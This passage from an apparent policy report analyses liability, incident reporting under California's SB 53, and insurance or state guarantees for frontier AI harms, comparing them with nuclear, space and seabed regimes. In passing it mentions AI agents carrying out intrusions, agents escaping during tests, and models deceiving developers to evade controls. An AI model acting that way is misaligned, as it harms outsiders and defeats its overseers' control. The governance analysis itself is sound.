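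Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough safety records reduce a responsible developer's exposure to liability by helping it prove that it took care. They cite research on nuclear security, based partly on work with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good records can also make insurance easier to get. Their argument about liability is plausible under negligence when the records show that the company found a problem and fixed it, but less plausible when a test reveals a danger that the company cannot fix and it wants to release the model anyway.

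Lawmakers could protect internal investigations from use in court. By the end of 1996, at least 18 US states had some form of privilege for companies' environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman criticized these privileges too for failing to create the right incentives. For AI, a privilege would also keep evidence from victims who already have trouble proving their case.

### Whether SB 53 solves the problem

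Another approach is to penalize developers that fail to report safety incidents. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state, and less time if people are in imminent danger. These reports are exempt from public-records requests, which should make developers less afraid to file them. Large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

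The penalty is small compared with the damages a developer might avoid by hiding an incident. Suppose an intrusion caused $20 million of harm and reporting it would lead to full liability. If it went unreported, outsiders would have a 20 percent chance of tracing it to the developer. Reporting would cost $20 million, while concealment would have an expected cost of $4.2 million, even with a $1 million penalty if discovered. The penalty would have to exceed $80 million to make reporting cheaper, or $20 million if employees' reports raised the chance of discovery to 50 percent.

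Many incidents may also fall outside the law's scope. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, but the July intrusion injured nobody. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to produce such behavior. OpenAI could dispute whether its agents' conduct met that description.

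A duty to report incidents also does little if a company avoids discovering them. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and penalizing them if they do not follow it. But each developer writes its own framework, so one that never promised to check its agents' activity might not break any reporting duty if it overlooked an intrusion.

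SB 53 addresses only part of Ramakrishnan's warning, because it makes some concealment illegal but leaves developers with too little reason to look for problems. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for a developer that harmed someone and had failed to take reasonable measures to discover and disclose such incidents, or had not hired competent independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable if the company had not hired those investigators. Like Arlen and Kraakman's composite rule, these measures would make failing to investigate cost the company more than investigating.

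Even then, a victim would have to win a case, which may be impossible if nobody knows whose agent caused the harm. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that developers should be legally required to investigate their risks, and that independent experts or officials should have the power to check their work before anyone is hurt.

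## Insurance and state guarantees when damages exceed a company's assets

A developer that loses in court can pay only what it owns. Nuclear power, spaceflight and seabed mining raised this problem before AI did, and governments have tried to solve it by making insurers, the rest of the industry or the state pay as well.

### Nuclear power

The US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when the nuclear industry was widely thought unlikely to build reactors without a limit on its liability. The act makes a plant's owner liable for damage to the public up to a cap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the order of payment and the figures for 2025:

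1. The plant's insurer pays the first $500 million.
2. The owners of all 95 reactors in the system then share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. Owners who had nothing to do with the accident pay as much as the one who caused it.
3. If that is not enough, the owners pay a surcharge of up to 5 percent, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. Congress then decides whether to provide more.

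According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), reactor owners must give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation. Each owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the industry's full share would take more than six years.

Owners also have safety duties. They need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilizing and cleaning up the site. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its customers, sells this cover.

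After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million. No US accident has yet required the other reactor owners to contribute. The 2011 Fukushima disaster caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, and the Japanese government had to intervene. The liability limit for a similar US accident involving three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion.

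A site with one reactor pays an average premium of about $1.1 million a year for its $500 million of cover. Ignoring expenses, the insurer would break even if it paid out in full about once every 450 years. Critics call the cap a subsidy because the owner pays nothing for the risk of harm above it. Supporters reply that victims have a guaranteed source of money, which ordinary tort law might not provide.

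The act treats contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites differently. The government reimburses their entire liability, up to $16.6 billion, so damages give them little reason to be careful. Instead, the department can fine them for breaking safety rules, and their directors and employees can face criminal penalties for knowing and willful violations.

Many other countries belong to the Paris Convention of 1960 or the Vienna Convention of 1963. Both make only the nuclear plant's operator liable, even without fault, so victims cannot sue the reactor's designer. The operator must carry insurance, and if it falls short, the operator's government must pay the difference up to the operator's liability limit. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* notes that such systems also limit how long victims have to claim.

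### Satellites, seabed mining and the 2006 principles

Under the Space Liability Convention, the launching state pays first, even if a private company owned the satellite. The state is liable regardless of fault for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The convention sets no cap and requires no insurance, but the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to authorize and continually supervise private operators. States can pass some of the cost on to companies. For example, a 1988 US law made launch companies insure against the largest probable loss, up to $500 million, and promised government money for a further amount above the insurance if Congress approved it.

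In January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent nearly C$14 million on the search and cleanup, claimed about C$6 million from the Soviet Union and accepted C$3 million in 1981. The settlement did not say that the Soviet Union was liable, and lawyers still dispute whether cleanup costs count as damage under the convention. Canada recovered only about a fifth of its costs, even though it did not have to prove fault. By the earlier calculation, a government that counted its industry's costs as its own would not require more safety spending if it expected to pay so small a share.

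States that sponsor private seabed miners have a lighter burden. Nauru, a small Pacific state that sponsored a mining company, raised the question of what such states could owe, and the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an advisory opinion in 2011. Under that opinion, the company pays for damage from its own wrongful acts, and the state pays only for damage caused by a breach of its own duties. These are mostly duties of due diligence, including making sure that the company assesses environmental impacts.

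If the state has done all this and the company cannot pay, the victims bear the rest of the loss. The chamber suggested a trust fund to cover this gap. It also refused to set lower standards for poorer states, because companies might then choose "sponsoring States of convenience". A frontier developer could similarly move to a country with weak rules.

The International Law Commission's non-binding 2006 principles on allocating loss from hazardous activities recommend that states make operators liable without fault, require insurance or other financial security, create industry funds where appropriate, and provide extra money if these do not cover the damages. The principles define the operator as whoever controls the activity when the accident happens, which for an AI agent could be the developer, the deployer or both.

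| Regime | Who pays first | Who pays next | Limit | Main safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act | The plant's insurer, up to $500 million | All reactor owners, then anyone Congress chooses | About $16.3 billion for an accident at one reactor | Federal license, cleanup insurance |
| Paris Convention and its Brussels supplement, as revised in 2004 | The operator and its insurer, at least €700 million | The plant's home state up to €1.2 billion, then all member states together | €1.5 billion, unless national law provides more | Set by national licensing law |
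| Vienna Convention, as revised in 1997 | The operator and its insurer | The plant's home state, if the insurance falls short or national law gives the operator a lower limit | At least 300 million units of the IMF's reserve currency, roughly $400 million | Set by national licensing law |
| Space Liability Convention | The launching state | Any other launching state, since they are jointly liable | None | Authorize and supervise private operators, under the Outer Space Treaty |
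| Seabed mining | The mining company | The sponsoring state, but only for its own breach | None | Suitable laws, precaution, impact assessment |
| 2006 principles (not binding) | The operator and its insurer | An industry fund, then the state | Left to each state | Notify affected states and respond to the accident |

### How companies respond to liabilities they cannot pay

Large liabilities can also change which companies do dangerous work. A small firm can pay out its profits for years and own little by the time its workers fall ill. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins examined how the number of small firms in US industries changed between 1967 and 1980, as lawsuits over slow-developing diseases became common. The number grew faster in industries where workers were more exposed to hazardous substances. They estimated that the incentive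 to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the US economy by about 20 percent. Other changes in these industries may explain part of the increase, since the data do not show why people founded the firms.

In *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (2002), Anna Alberini and David Austin compared toxic spills across US states and years, using the fact that states had adopted strict liability for toxic pollution at different times. Small producers accounted for a disproportionate share of the spills under strict liability, which suggests that richer companies had left some of their riskiest work to firms with fewer assets to lose. The laws' effect on total spills is harder to determine, because states with serious pollution also had more reason to adopt them.

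A frontier developer could try to limit its liability by assigning hacking tests to a contractor with few assets, or by releasing an open model through a subsidiary. Insurance requirements should therefore depend on how dangerous the activity is, not on the company's size, and parent companies should have to guarantee their subsidiaries' liabilities.

### The AI insurance market in 2025 and 2026

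Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that, as of March 2026, over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning it came from cyber, professional and general liability policies that neither mentioned AI nor charged for it.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI risk. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. In August, insurers were preparing to exclude AI risk, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers had not checked their cover.

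Insurers have no common standard for covering AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports a warning that policies that do not mention AI could lead to disputed claims. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new AI exclusions too. For example, if a company uses AI to screen job applicants and one of them sues for discrimination, the company's insurer might argue that the claim arose from AI and is therefore excluded.

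A few insurers sell policies that expressly cover AI. In 2025 Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched one that pays when a system performs worse than it did in initial tests, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95 to 85 percent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, combines insurance with safety standards and audits. Such products are better suited to smaller harms, such as a chatbot misleading customers, than to disasters, such as a model shutting down a power grid.

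Frontier developers have trouble insuring the largest risks. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. A year later, Anthropic told prospective investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers's *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

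Anthropic could pay for a $10 billion accident by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has $131 billion on hand, about eight times what the Price-Anderson system would provide for an accident at one reactor. But it has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, so after a larger disaster, victims might have to compete with its suppliers for the money.

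A sudden loss of insurance could do further damage. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies, which halted construction projects and grounded airliners until the government intervened. Trout and colleagues fear a similar withdrawal after an AI disaster. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) also argues for government action, on the grounds that a robust insurance market would speed up the use of AI.

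### When insurers improve safety

Insurance can weaken a company's reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by charging careless customers more, inspecting them, making them pay part of each loss, or refusing to cover them.

The developer in the earlier example has $4 billion, is strictly liable and could cause a $10 billion accident. The table shows its expected annual cost in millions of dollars, assuming that premiums equal the insurer's expected payments.

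| Insurance | Spend $0 on safety | Spend $10 million | Spend $40 million | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 50 | 56 | $10 million |
| Full cover, priced according to safety spending | 200 | 110 | 80 | $40 million |
| Full cover at a flat premium | Premium | Premium + 10 | Premium + 40 | $0 |
| Developer pays the first $4 billion, with a flat premium for the rest | Premium + 80 | Premium + 50 | Premium + 56 | $10 million |

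The rows for full cover illustrate Shavell's point that insurance tends to increase care only if the insurer can observe that care. If the insurer cannot, making the developer pay the first $4 billion restores the care it would have taken without insurance, and victims still receive full compensation. This assumes that the developer keeps $4 billion available after paying the premium.

Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found a similar effect in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011). A public fund in Michigan had paid to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks, without charging more for riskier tanks. When the fund stopped and owners turned to private insurers, leaks fell by more than 20 percent compared with states that kept such funds, because insurers gave owners a financial reason to replace leak-prone tanks early. But the safety of a frontier model is much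 harder for an insurer to assess than the age of a tank.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers have the most potential to reduce harm in catastrophic accidents that injure outsiders. Customers press companies to protect them, but put less pressure on companies to protect strangers. Competition and overconfident founders also leave more room for an insurer to improve safety, though whether it does depends on the structure of the market. Insurers competing for customers may charge too little, accept superficial compliance or help policyholders hide information. Trout and colleagues find signs of this last problem in cyber insurance, where fear of lawsuits has led companies to suppress the findings of investigations. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from wider use of AI insurance, but these warnings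 run against that interest.

### Proposals for compulsory cover and a common fund

In 2020 the European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other harm, but the European Commission did not adopt it. Such a rule could help someone injured by a delivery robot, but the caps are far too low to influence a frontier developer's decisions about catastrophic risk.

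*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) proposes a scheme closer to nuclear law. Frontier developers alone would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that caused or easily could have caused a catastrophe, and they would have to insure against that liability. Trout's 2025 article recommends that the requirement cover only catastrophic risks from a few major developers, encourage them to use a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, and bar each developer from relying on an insurer that it alone owns. By contrast, the US nuclear statute, reproduced by OpenJurist, allows self-insurance as financial protection. A rich AI company could probably self-insure too, but then no outsider with money at stake would inspect it.

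Other proposals would compensate victims without a lawsuit. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) considers no-fault compensation for harm by AI agents, alongside both ordinary liability and immunity for companies that accept audits. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes guarantee funds modeled on those in finance and funded at least partly by the AI industry. Such a fund would compensate people for harm that was legally unforeseeable or too expensive to litigate. It could also pay victims before anyone knew whose agent had attacked them, which took several days to establish after the Hugging Face intrusion. But the evidence from Michigan suggests that a flat levy would make companies less careful. The fund should therefore charge riskier developers more, and recover its payments from the responsible company once investigators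 identify it.

### What could transfer to frontier AI

Making one party exclusively liable spares victims a dispute over who controlled an AI agent. Nuclear law puts this liability on the plant's operator and protects the plant's designer, whereas Trout would put it on the developer that designed the AI model. Trout's rule suits a model that its developer runs, particularly in internal tests. It would work poorly if a hospital carelessly gave an agent access to its pharmacy accounts, unless the developer could recover money from the hospital. Trout and colleagues note that exclusive liability usually allows such claims.

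Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, and argue for similar responsibility in AI.

If the six companies in the White House accord set up a shared fund, each would have to contribute $2.5 billion to match the $15 billion that reactor owners share, or $15 billion to cover damage on the scale of Fukushima. Each would then have a reason to monitor the others' safety, although competitors might resist sharing the information this requires.

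Collecting the money only after an accident would be risky. Reactor owners can usually keep selling electricity, but an AI disaster could reduce the whole industry's revenue and share prices at once. AI companies should therefore pay a substantial part in advance. Catastrophe bonds could add money from investors, who lose their investment if a specified disaster happens. Trout and colleagues expect these bonds to be expensive and provide only a small share of the cover, partly because investors know much less about the risks than developers do.

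Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. If six developers operated for five years without a catastrophe, those 30 company-years would still be statistically compatible with an annual risk of nearly 10 percent per company. Supporting the 0.4 percent risk in the example would require about 750 company-years without a catastrophe, even if the technology did not change.

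Nuclear insurers also started without a long history of accidents, but engineers can study how pumps, valves and cooling systems fail. Nobody understands the parts of a frontier model as well. Trout and colleagues propose using safety tests and recent incidents in place of past claims, and repeating the tests as models change. An insurer could have charged more to a developer whose agents escaped during tests, or to one that left its monitor off. The tests would be more useful for choosing between two safeguards than for estimating the chance of a disaster. Insurers could therefore inspect developers and require safeguards before they could set accurate prices.

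Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurance could handle catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. Only governments could provide most of the cover for larger ones. A state guarantee could prevent insurers from withdrawing suddenly, but it could also reduce care. There is evidence that the US guarantee for terrorism insurance, which Trout and colleagues call a straight subsidy, has reduced care.

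A cap on liability raises the same problem because it limits what the company pays but not the harm. In the example, a strictly liable developer would take too little care if its liability for the $10 billion accident were capped below $5 billion, however rich it was. A government offering a guarantee should therefore charge for it and impose enforceable safety rules. The rules for the Department of Energy's contractors show that a government can punish violations even when it pays all the damages.

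Insurance or a state guarantee for AI harm would need to define the events it covers. Inspectors can measure a release of radiation, and Canada could trace the debris of the satellite Cosmos 954 to the Soviet Union, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" for insurance. Trout's proposal would also lead to disputes over whether an event "easily could have" caused a catastrophe. A narrower rule could cover death, injury and damage to essential services, and require developers to keep records that identify their agents.

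None of these arrangements could compensate for the worst outcomes. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion of health-related losses in the United States alone, about 600 times the Price-Anderson total for one reactor, and they accept that no institution can insure against human extinction. For risks of that size, compensation matters less than the conditions a company must meet before it can operate. US federal law requires a license and insurance to run a nuclear power plant, but requires neither to train a frontier model.
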